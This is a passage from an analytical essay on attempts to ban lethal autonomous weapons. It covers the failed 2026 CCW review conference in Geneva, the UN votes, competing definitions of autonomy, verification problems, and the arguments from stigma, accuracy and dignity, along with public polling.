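Supporters of the earlier bans avoided the veto by negotiating somewhere else. In October 1996, after a CCW conference had produced only a complicated protocol restricting landmines, 75 states met in Ottawa. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by challenging them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions in 2006, announcing a separate process on the last day of a CCW conference that had failed to agree on negotiations. The nuclear ban went through the UN General Assembly. All three negotiations allowed decisions on substance by a two-thirds majority. The landmine and cluster munition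 negotiators never had to use that rule, but under consensus the Netherlands alone could have blocked the nuclear ban treaty.

Human Rights Watch finds four features that these processes had in common and the CCW lacks:

- Common purpose: the participants agreed at the start that they wanted a ban, so they could argue about its details.
- Voting: a minority could not block the result, which gave everyone a reason to compromise.
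- Deadlines: the negotiators set a date early, and each treaty took between seven and fifteen months from the launch of the process to adoption.
- Inclusivity: small and medium-sized states, international organisations, campaigners and survivors all took part, although the nuclear negotiators shut campaigners out of the final drafting.

Common purpose and inclusivity conflict, because a process that asks governments to accept the goal before they enter will attract many kinds of country but few opponents. The effect varies by weapon. More than half of the states with cluster munitions took part in negotiating the ban on them, as did two-thirds of the producers and users, while no nuclear-armed state helped to write the nuclear ban. The four features explain how willing states can finish a treaty quickly, but not whether it will influence unwilling ones.

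### The votes in New York

Since 2023 the General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, first in its disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, and then in full session. These are the votes for and against:

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 to 5 | 152 to 4 |
| 2024 | 161 to 3 | 166 to 3 |
| 2025 | 156 to 5 | 164 to 6 |

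In autumn 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Russia and Belarus have been the most consistent opponents. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that India, Mali and Niger joined them in voting no in committee that year. All but Niger voted no again in the full Assembly. In 2024, according to the United Nations, India abstained and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no.

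The United States changed sides in 2025. It had voted for the 2023 resolution, as Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) reported, and in 2024 it neither opposed the text nor abstained. But at the end of 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a companion resolution on military AI, according to a United Nations press release. In the same session, votes against the autonomous weapons resolution rose from three to six, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows.

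These majorities are larger than the 122 votes for the nuclear ban treaty, but they backed much weaker measures. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, reports that the 2024 resolution arranged informal talks in New York. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish drafting elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, observes that the resolutions mostly refer the subject back to Geneva. A government can vote for more talks without accepting any limit on its weapons, as the United States did in 2023.

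Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, but only a little over 70 that had said they were ready to negotiate one on the basis of the CCW's draft.

Some of the reluctant states are not military powers. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, as did China, India, Israel and Türkiye. Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty a few months later. Creutz thinks they probably abstained for a similar reason, to keep every option open against Russia.

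### Five days in Geneva

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty treated the one in November 2026 as their best chance. In September the CCW's expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in Geo News, 2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In October, 50 states, including Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany, asked the conference for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

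The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about observers' rights. Russia blocked the agenda, so the first day went largely to procedure (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

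By the middle of the week the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, about three-quarters of the CCW's membership. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but about a dozen states wanted to do it in one year.

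*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to that proposal. Løvold writes from Geneva and wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets around all the proposal's operative parts to mark disagreement. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. They first accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption too.

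At about two in the morning, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that "elaborate" was the compromise (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

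Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had been filibustering, while the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. But the United States opposed a binding treaty and had suggested taking five years to work out a mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the same reporting, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, and France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. That preference is hard to reconcile with the French and German signatures on the October appeal, unless the two governments wanted negotiations to begin but had not decided to be bound by the result. The figure of 98 may therefore overstate how many states would join a treaty.

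### What the states agreed, and how people took it

States will spend two years working out an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus. The expert group is to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons"). That recommendation also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can refuse a binding instrument in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

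The CCW's wording has advanced a little. In 2021 it told its experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In November 2023 it asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes it. The object is now an instrument rather than just its elements. At this rate the CCW might one day reach a treaty, but moving from possible measures to an instrument has taken five years, and that instrument may be voluntary.

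Whether people welcomed the outcome depended on what they compared it with. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss foreign ministry statement calling it "a significant step forward". Switzerland had reason to be pleased, since it had chaired the conference. An unnamed diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had put up many obstacles, but that a protocol "remains a possibility". Both judgements are reasonable if the alternative was no mandate at all.

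Campaigners had wanted a treaty, and they criticised the result. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. Her colleague Bonnie Docherty, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear treaties, pointed out that states can negotiate a treaty within fifteen months. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement. He complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to go elsewhere.

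### Should supporters leave?

Bergstrom (2019), in *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty*, gave the clearest argument for staying. Armies all over the world had used landmines and cluster munitions for decades, so a treaty could do a lot of good by restraining them even if the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But Bergstrom expected only the most advanced militaries to have autonomous weapons for some time. A treaty that left out nearly all of those militaries would restrain almost nobody, and she found it hard to imagine Russia feeling bound by the stigma of a treaty it had not helped to write.

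Bergstrom preferred a more modest treaty inside the CCW, and thought the United States could make it possible. In 1995 the Pentagon adopted a limited national ban on blinding lasers while the CCW was still negotiating, and American diplomats used it to broker a compromise. She hoped that a 2012 Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" could be used the same way.

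Seven years later, Bergstrom's objection to a separate treaty still has force, but her alternative looks much weaker. The United States has moved further from binding rules, and Russia refused even a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Bergstrom was comparing a strong treaty without the major powers to a modest one with them. If they will not accept the modest one either, the only realistic choice may be between a treaty without them and no treaty.

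Creutz adds that moving to another forum could duplicate work and further alienate the states with the most advanced weapons. She thinks advocates of strict rules would get further with great powers by using soft law, or non-binding political commitments. But she says Russia opposes soft law as well, so this advice can apply only to the other great powers. Still, she wants governments to value approaches outside the UN if the CCW fails.

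Supporters of moving the talks out of the CCW do not think they need every military power. Human Rights Watch argues that a separate negotiation would be open to all states, and that those that stayed away would not be there to weaken the text. It also argues that moving the talks would not be an act of bad faith, because the CCW's members agreed in 2019 that their convention was "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which allows for others.

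States could also try to get around the veto without leaving the CCW. Article 8 of the convention lets any member propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it if a majority of members agree. The campaign puts that majority at 65 states. Before the review conference, 66 CCW members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, one more than needed. The margin would be comfortable if most of the 98 states that spoke up in Geneva put their support in writing. But a majority can only get the conference started, and Russia can still block the protocol there if the states that attend keep the CCW's habit of consensus.

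### What cheap drones change

Bergstrom's argument depends on her forecast that few countries would have autonomous weapons. Deen reports that armies and armed groups now use drones in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars. This does not disprove her forecast, because news reports often fail to distinguish between types of drones, and people still steer many of them. Creutz wrote in May 2026 that it remained unclear whether fully autonomous weapons had ever killed people on the battlefield. The most cited incident is the alleged use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against fighters in Libya in 2020. In August the campaign stated that armies were deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Creutz is more careful, but she agrees that human oversight of some weapons used there is shrinking.

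If the trend continues, many countries will be able to buy or build a drone that picks its own targets, so a treaty without the great powers would have far more users to restrain than Bergstrom expected. West African states are already pushing for a regional ban, partly because they think terrorism and armed conflict make their region especially vulnerable. A ban among countries like these would be useful even if the United States and Russia ignored it.

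But cheap drones also weaken the case for a treaty. The governments that want them most are often at war, and Ukraine's conduct under the Mine Ban Treaty suggests that such a government may not keep a promise it made in peacetime. Armed groups cannot join treaties. Having more users makes a treaty more worthwhile only if a good share of them would obey it.

Supporters also expect a treaty to work by restricting suppliers. If 100 countries joined and promised not to help anyone build drones that choose human targets, a Belgian company could no longer sell a camera to a manufacturer it knew was putting it into such a drone. But the manufacturer could say the camera was for a piloted model, or buy one in a country outside the treaty. The trade in landmines dried up partly because so many governments stopped wanting them, whereas demand for drones is growing. Restricting suppliers would probably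 make autonomous drones slower and more expensive to build, but not rare. China's membership would help a great deal, but Creutz notes that Beijing wants agreement on definitions and scope before it will accept a treaty, and that it is developing these weapons in the meantime.

American allies would put less pressure on the United States over autonomous weapons than they did over landmines, which most of them had given up. Seven countries led the push in Geneva for a treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Only Belgium belongs to NATO. The allies that matter most to American military planning, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, preferred a non-binding text.

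The best reason to go ahead is that a finished treaty could shape later law. Other governments could borrow its definitions and duties without joining, as the Obama administration borrowed the wording of the Mine Ban Treaty in 2014. Its members could also use it as a minimum in later negotiations with the military powers. The treaty could have these effects even if it did not shame Russia, but timing matters. Creutz warns that armies will find it difficult to give up autonomous weapons once they have built them into their forces. The CCW's own instrument may also set a looser standard first, and Human Rights Watch has argued that voluntary guidelines would make any weapon that followed them look legitimate. If supporters started a separate negotiation in early 2027 and finished within Docherty's fifteen months, they would have a treaty by the spring of 2028, the year the CCW is due to produce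 its text.

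## Why autonomy is harder to define and check than a warhead

A treaty written without the military powers would still have to define what it forbids, and outsiders would have to be able to tell who was doing it. This is the first premise of the argument from stigma, and it holds fairly well for nuclear weapons. A warhead contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which give off radiation and require large, distinctive plants to produce. It also remains a warhead whether or not anyone plans to use it.

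Autonomy is something a weapon does, often through software alone. An army can switch it on for one mission and off for the next, or add it through an update to a drone it bought years ago. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence. Creutz cites Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack, as an example of a machine that can act on its own by following preset steps.

### Four definitions and four weapons

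The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets itself. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, uses almost the same test. But it separates "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are intended to attack only targets an operator has selected, and it exempts mines.

China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China listed five basic characteristics of an autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of the circumstances, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expected.

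The CCW's definition has changed several times. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The version that the group adopted in September 2026 depends on what a system "is capable of". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that a system's purpose and primary function were irrelevant, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them. He also said that a weapon counts if it picks its own targets from a general category, and contrasted this with a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified. A weapon sent only against such a formation therefore seems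 to fall outside the definition.

The table applies each definition to a landmine, a ship's missile defence gun, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles over an area until it has something to attack) and a drone that loses its radio link. The drone has two rows because the answer depends on when somebody chose the target. Governments could dispute some of these answers.

| Weapon | Red Cross | US directive | China | CCW text of 2026 |
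|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | Exempt | No | Doubtful |
| Ship's gun firing at missiles without an order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drone that loses its link and homes in on the target its pilot chose | No | No, semi-autonomous | No | No, unless it can also choose targets |
| Drone that loses its link and finds a new target | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

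A landmine fits the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon because its sensor sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. It also has four of China's five characteristics, lacking only the ability to learn. The July 2024 CCW draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. The text now also requires a weapon to "identify" its target, so a government can argue that landmines are excluded because a pressure plate does not identify anything.

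Three of the definitions cover the ship's gun, although few people object to it. The Pentagon exempts defensive guns of this kind from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recall that Human Rights Watch, in its first report on the subject, treated such guns as precursors of the weapons it feared. If a definition covers both the gun and a drone that hunts people, owning a weapon that meets it cannot be a disgrace in itself. Stop Killer Robots (2025) accepts this and asks for a broad definition, with separate prohibitions and duties for weapons within it.

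Some loitering munitions search for their own targets, some wait for an operator to choose one from a video feed, and some can do either. An army with the third kind might promise to use only the manual setting. Under the CCW's text, the munition still counts as an autonomous weapon because it has the capability. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons leaves more room for argument because it depends on what a weapon is intended to do. A capability test is harder to evade, but it leaves unclear whether a drone counts if a software update would let it choose its own targets.

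A drone that loses contact with its pilot may still fly on and hit a target. The pilot may have chosen that target before the link failed, or the drone may have selected it afterward. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable to select new targets after losing their link. An outsider watching the strike from the ground could not tell whether the drone met this requirement.

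China's definition of autonomous weapons covers none of the four weapons, and possibly no existing weapon. China can therefore condemn autonomous weapons as it defines them and keep everything it is building. Creutz mentions a robot dog carrying a machine gun, which China presented in 2024, and a mothership drone for launching swarms, which first flew successfully in December 2025.

### Meaningful human control

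Because autonomous weapons are so hard to define, campaigners have turned to defining the role of the person using them. Their term, "meaningful human control", is meant to exclude cases in which a person is only nominally involved.

Engineers and soldiers often describe a person as in the loop if the weapon needs that person's approval to use lethal force, on the loop if the person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if the person cannot intervene. These labels are not enough to determine whether control is meaningful. An operator who has to approve thirty targets in ten minutes is in the loop, but she has twenty seconds for each and may know nothing about it beyond a label on her screen. A naval officer who only supervises a missile defence gun may have more control, if he has limited where and when it can fire and can turn it off.

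The December 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests how to achieve it. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning as it goes. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

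Governments still disagree about how much understanding and predictability is enough, as Kmentt explains in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The final text of September 2026 kept the requirement for human judgement and control. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The expert group had repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

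Those references mattered because a commander cannot control a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict. Without them, governments are freer to decide what control means. Türkiye said on record that the text should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants to leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If each government interprets the standard for itself, outsiders have little basis for accusing any of them of violating it.

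### The two-tier approach and what the draft prohibits

Most of the diplomats who want new rules now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war and regulate the rest so that armies use them lawfully. Creutz lists Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among its leading supporters. China accepts the approach in principle, but its definition would leave almost nothing in the prohibited tier.

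The December 2025 draft contains three prohibitions on use:

- Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or cannot otherwise be used in compliance with the laws of war.
- Nobody may use one if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as those laws require.
- Nobody may use one to attack civilians or civilian objects.

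The laws of war already forbid all of this with any weapon. The second prohibition adds the most, because it applies the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to machines whose behaviour people cannot foresee. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that an earlier draft, from November 2024, went further and prohibited using these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A year later the text said only that such control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it.

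Under the December draft, states were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and related matters the day before the group adopted its report. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that session, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Without such a paragraph, the text deals mainly with use, which makes it much less like the nuclear ban, which prohibits even owning the weapon.

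The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions so that it would do more than restate existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that also appears in the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a day. A machine that has learned to treat the bus as a target may strike it after the soldiers have left and the civilians have returned.

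These additions would make banned weapons easier to identify because they describe what the weapon attacks. The draft's main prohibition depends on whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and no government will admit to owning one that cannot. Critics would have to win a technical argument about each system before they could shame anyone for having it.

### What inspectors could and could not check

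The December draft has no provision for inspections. It calls for each government to review its own weapons, investigate its own incidents, and share its practices voluntarily within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye added that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data, which an inspector would most want to see.

Even a government willing to be inspected could prove only some facts about its drones. Inspectors could count them, measure their explosive charges and check whether they have radio receivers. A drone that cannot receive commands after launch has no pilot, but it may be flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing a target. A camera and a fast processor are weak evidence of autonomy, because piloted drones use them too. On a test range, inspectors could cut the link and watch what the drone did next.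 Picking a new target would prove that it could do so without a pilot, but flying home would show only how it behaved that day with the software it was running. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the program and compare it with the one on other drones, but the owner could install a different program after they left.

Records of past attacks are more promising. Each weapon could keep a tamper-resistant log of who chose the target and when. A government accused of removing human control could then rebut the accusation by opening the log, and refusing to open it would look suspicious. But this works best for governments that have agreed to keep such logs, which excludes the governments that the argument from stigma is about, since they have agreed to nothing.

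The Kargu-2 case in Libya shows how hard it is to verify autonomy without records. More than six years later, nobody has publicly established whether the drone chose its own targets. Creutz observes that the states and companies developing such weapons seem unwilling to take a position on incidents like this.

### The reply from the landmine ban

Supporters of a treaty can reply that the landmine ban changed what many armies do even though its verification is also weak. The ban has no permanent inspectorate. Members report on their own stockpiles and can request a fact-finding mission if they suspect cheating, but the campaigners who compile the *Landmine Monitor* do much of the checking.

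The landmine ban also contains a better precedent than campaigners usually mention. The American Claymore is a small box that sprays steel balls. The Mine Ban Treaty allows a soldier to fire it by remote command but forbids rigging it to a tripwire for the victim to set off. The same device is therefore legal or illegal depending on whether a person decides when it fires. Every member of the treaty has accepted this distinction, which is close to the one campaigners want to draw for drones.

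A tripwire is a physical object that a deminer can photograph. Mines also stay in the ground for years, where people can dig them up and often work out who made them. Weak verification was enough for mines because campaigners could use this evidence to accuse a government of laying them, even without any power to inspect. A drone, however, usually destroys itself in the attack, and even if the wreck is intact, investigators may not be able to tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

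### Whether a way of fighting can carry a stigma

A practice can be stigmatised even if it involves no distinctive object. Torture requires no special equipment, yet governments that practise it usually deny it or call it something else. Chlorine purifies drinking water in most of the world's cities, but using it as a weapon is a disgrace. The campaign can therefore still succeed even though autonomy is a function, which Rosert and Sauer saw as an obstacle to stigmatising it.

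Torture survivors, however, can describe what their interrogators did, and doctors can recognise the effects of a chlorine attack. Someone who survives a drone strike usually can't tell whether a person chose the target. Evidence of that has to come from those who make or use the weapon, such as an operator's account, a leaked manual or a manufacturer's brochure. So the premise that the banned thing can be identified holds for autonomous weapons mainly when their holders are open about them.

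Some companies are currently open about the autonomy in their weapons because it helps to sell them. If autonomy became disgraceful, the easiest response would be to stop advertising it without changing the software. The stigma would then fall mostly on the companies and armies that had been honest, unless a treaty or a buyer also required companies and armies to keep records that outsiders could check.

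## Banning a weapon early: victims, dignity and public opinion

A drone strike rarely leaves evidence of who or what chose the target, so campaigners against autonomous weapons have trouble finding victims who can speak with authority about these weapons. The nuclear ban campaign had many survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, known as hibakusha, who have spent decades describing what the bombs did to them, and nobody disputes which weapon it was. Setsuko Thurlow, who was thirteen when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, accepted the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize on ICAN's behalf with Beatrice Fihn. People who lived near test sites have spoken too, and Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other powers tested their bombs, led the treaty members' early work on helping victims.

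Even victims of nuclear weapons can be hard to identify. A cancer that appears thirty years after a nuclear test may have another cause, so it is hard to decide whom the treaty's members should help. Victims' testimony did far more to persuade states without nuclear weapons than to persuade those that have them.

### Campaigning without survivors

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have partly relied on imagined victims. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch wrote to ask for his support in 2013 and warned that a robot might attack children playing with toy guns. Russell later helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny armed drone, and unknown attackers then use such drones against the US Congress and university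 students. Millions of people watched it, and news outlets gradually began to illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with stills from the film instead of pictures of the Terminator.

But a government can dismiss a film more easily than it can dismiss a survivor. At the CCW meeting where *Slaughterbots* premiered, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why delegates were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. However, a Turkish manufacturer had presented its Kargu drone earlier that year.

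Real victims of AI weapons may help the campaign less than landmine survivors helped the one against mines. Kargu drones reportedly hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and the public is likely to feel less sympathy for those fighters than for a farmer who steps on a mine.

Campaigners also appeal to public opinion, which has some standing in the laws of war. Under the Martens Clause, people not covered by an existing rule remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". If most people find it repugnant for machines to decide whom to kill, campaigners can use the clause to argue for a ban before these weapons have killed many people.

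### Why the great powers gave up blinding lasers

The best precedent for banning a weapon before it has many victims is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. By then the American army had prototypes and a Chinese manufacturer was offering a model for sale. The protocol forbids its members to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but does not forbid building or owning them. It also exempts lasers used for other purposes, such as measuring the distance to a tank or disabling its sights, that blind someone by accident.

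The great powers lost little by agreeing to ban blinding lasers. The weapon needs a clear line of sight to the enemy, and a soldier with a clear line of sight can usually shoot instead. Armies kept their guns, as well as the lasers they used for aiming and for attacking optical equipment. They also had to consider that an enemy could use blinding lasers against their own troops.

The weapon was also easy to condemn without many victims, because the Red Cross could draw on what doctors already knew about people who had lost their sight in other ways.

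Autonomous weapons are harder to give up. Piloted drones are only a partial substitute, because they can be jammed and their operators react more slowly than a machine. An autonomous drone also kills with the same explosives as a piloted one, so the injuries do not seem especially cruel. It may also soon be too late for an early ban, since Heller (2023) reports offensive use of weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and by both sides in Ukraine.

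The laser ban is weak evidence for the argument from stigma, because the United States, Russia and China, the states most likely to build the weapon, all joined the protocol. They gave up something they did not much want, so we can learn little from this case about whether a ban could keep them from building something they do want.

### The argument from accuracy

The laws of war require armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants and never to target civilians deliberately. Campaigners have argued from the start that autonomous weapons could not make this distinction. A person's status often depends on context. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a hunter or a guard, and someone who was fighting a minute ago may now be trying to surrender. Judging such cases takes an understanding of social situations that is hard to program.

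In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer agree that current machines lack this understanding but think campaigners rely too much on that argument. They trace the argument's popularity to earlier successful campaigns. The landmine campaign described mines as weapons that cannot tell a soldier from a child, and campaigners against cluster munitions extended that stigma by comparing unexploded bomblets to mines. But if software becomes able to tell soldiers from civilians, the main objection to autonomous weapons becomes an argument for using them. American and British delegates have already told the CCW that automated targeting can reduce the risk to civilians.

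The argument also leaves room for compromises that campaigners may not want. If the only problem is danger to civilians, governments can offer to use autonomous weapons only where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas. The argument also implies that nothing is wrong with a machine hunting down soldiers, as long as it does so accurately. Rosert and Sauer reject that because soldiers have human dignity too.

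### The argument from dignity

Rosert and Sauer argue that dignity requires, at a minimum, that humans make the decision to kill. A machine does not understand what it means to take a life. When it selects a person because sensor readings match a pattern, it reduces that person to a data point, however accurate the sensors are.

Critics reply that the victim is dead whether a human or a machine decides to kill. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death is arbitrary if nobody meaningfully decided on it, and that the decision matters even more to the society doing the killing. They fear that a society may lose touch with its humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed.

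The reply about arbitrary deaths is hard to limit to autonomous weapons. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and often never see the people they kill, so much of ordinary warfare violates dignity if dignity requires a decision about each person. But if someone only has to judge the attack as a whole, a commander who sends an autonomous drone to a battlefield she has studied may meet the requirement. Defenders of the dignity argument need to say how specific the human decision must be, which is also the disputed question about meaningful human control.

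Critics also call dignity too vague to base a rule on. Rosert and Sauer point out that the laws of war already depend on proportionality and unnecessary suffering, which are vague too. This is a fair answer, although armies and courts have spent much longer working out what those terms require.

The hardest objection to the dignity argument is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that piloted drones hit civilians by mistake in 8 of every 100 strikes and autonomous drones in 5. Someone who puts dignity first must accept three more mistaken strikes per hundred to keep a person in charge. But that comparison assumes armies would carry out the same number of strikes with either drone. If autonomous drones are cheap and need no pilots, an army might carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, and mistaken strikes would rise from 8 to 15.

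Russell makes the same point about how often armies would use these weapons, and considers the focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake". He worries more about accurate weapons than inaccurate ones. Since no human has to supervise each drone, one person could launch a million, and a well-programmed swarm could kill every man of fighting age in a city. This argument grows stronger as the technology improves, and it appeals to governments' self-interest. Russell compares it to the warnings American scientists gave President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. Nixon came to accept that such weapons would make the country less safe, and renounced them in 1969. But when Russell presented his case in Geneva in 2015, it pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and annoyed the Americans and the British.

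### What people say when pollsters ask

The best-known polls on the subject are a series that Ipsos conducted for the campaign. They described lethal autonomous weapons as "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention" and asked people how they felt about their use in war. In the latest round, which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, 61 percent were opposed, 21 percent in favour and 17 percent unsure, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76 percent. India was the only country with a majority in favour, at 56 percent, though the Indian sample was more urban and educated than the country's population.

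The poll also found majorities against the weapons in countries that are developing them, including 58 percent in Russia, 55 percent in the United States and 53 percent each in China and Israel, according to Stop Killer Robots. Some of these figures vary considerably between rounds. The 2018 poll, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found 60 percent opposed in China and 41 percent in Israel.

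Among opponents in the latest round, 66 percent said that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42 percent worried about technical failures. These answers seem to support the dignity argument, but the question mentioned no advantage that the weapons might have, and people who pick a moral reason from a list may not hold to it when that means giving something up.

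Support for a treaty is higher still. A YouGov survey for the campaign in ten European countries found 73 percent in favour of their country working towards an international ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019). That question did not mention any drawbacks either.

More recent research suggests that people object more to lethal autonomy than to military AI in general. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country found that system the least appropriate. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept it, but this principle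 had little bearing on their view of military AI in general, which depended more on whether they thought AI was good for society. Campaigners can therefore hope to stigmatise killing without human control, but they should not expect the stigma to spread to software that suggests targets to an officer.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

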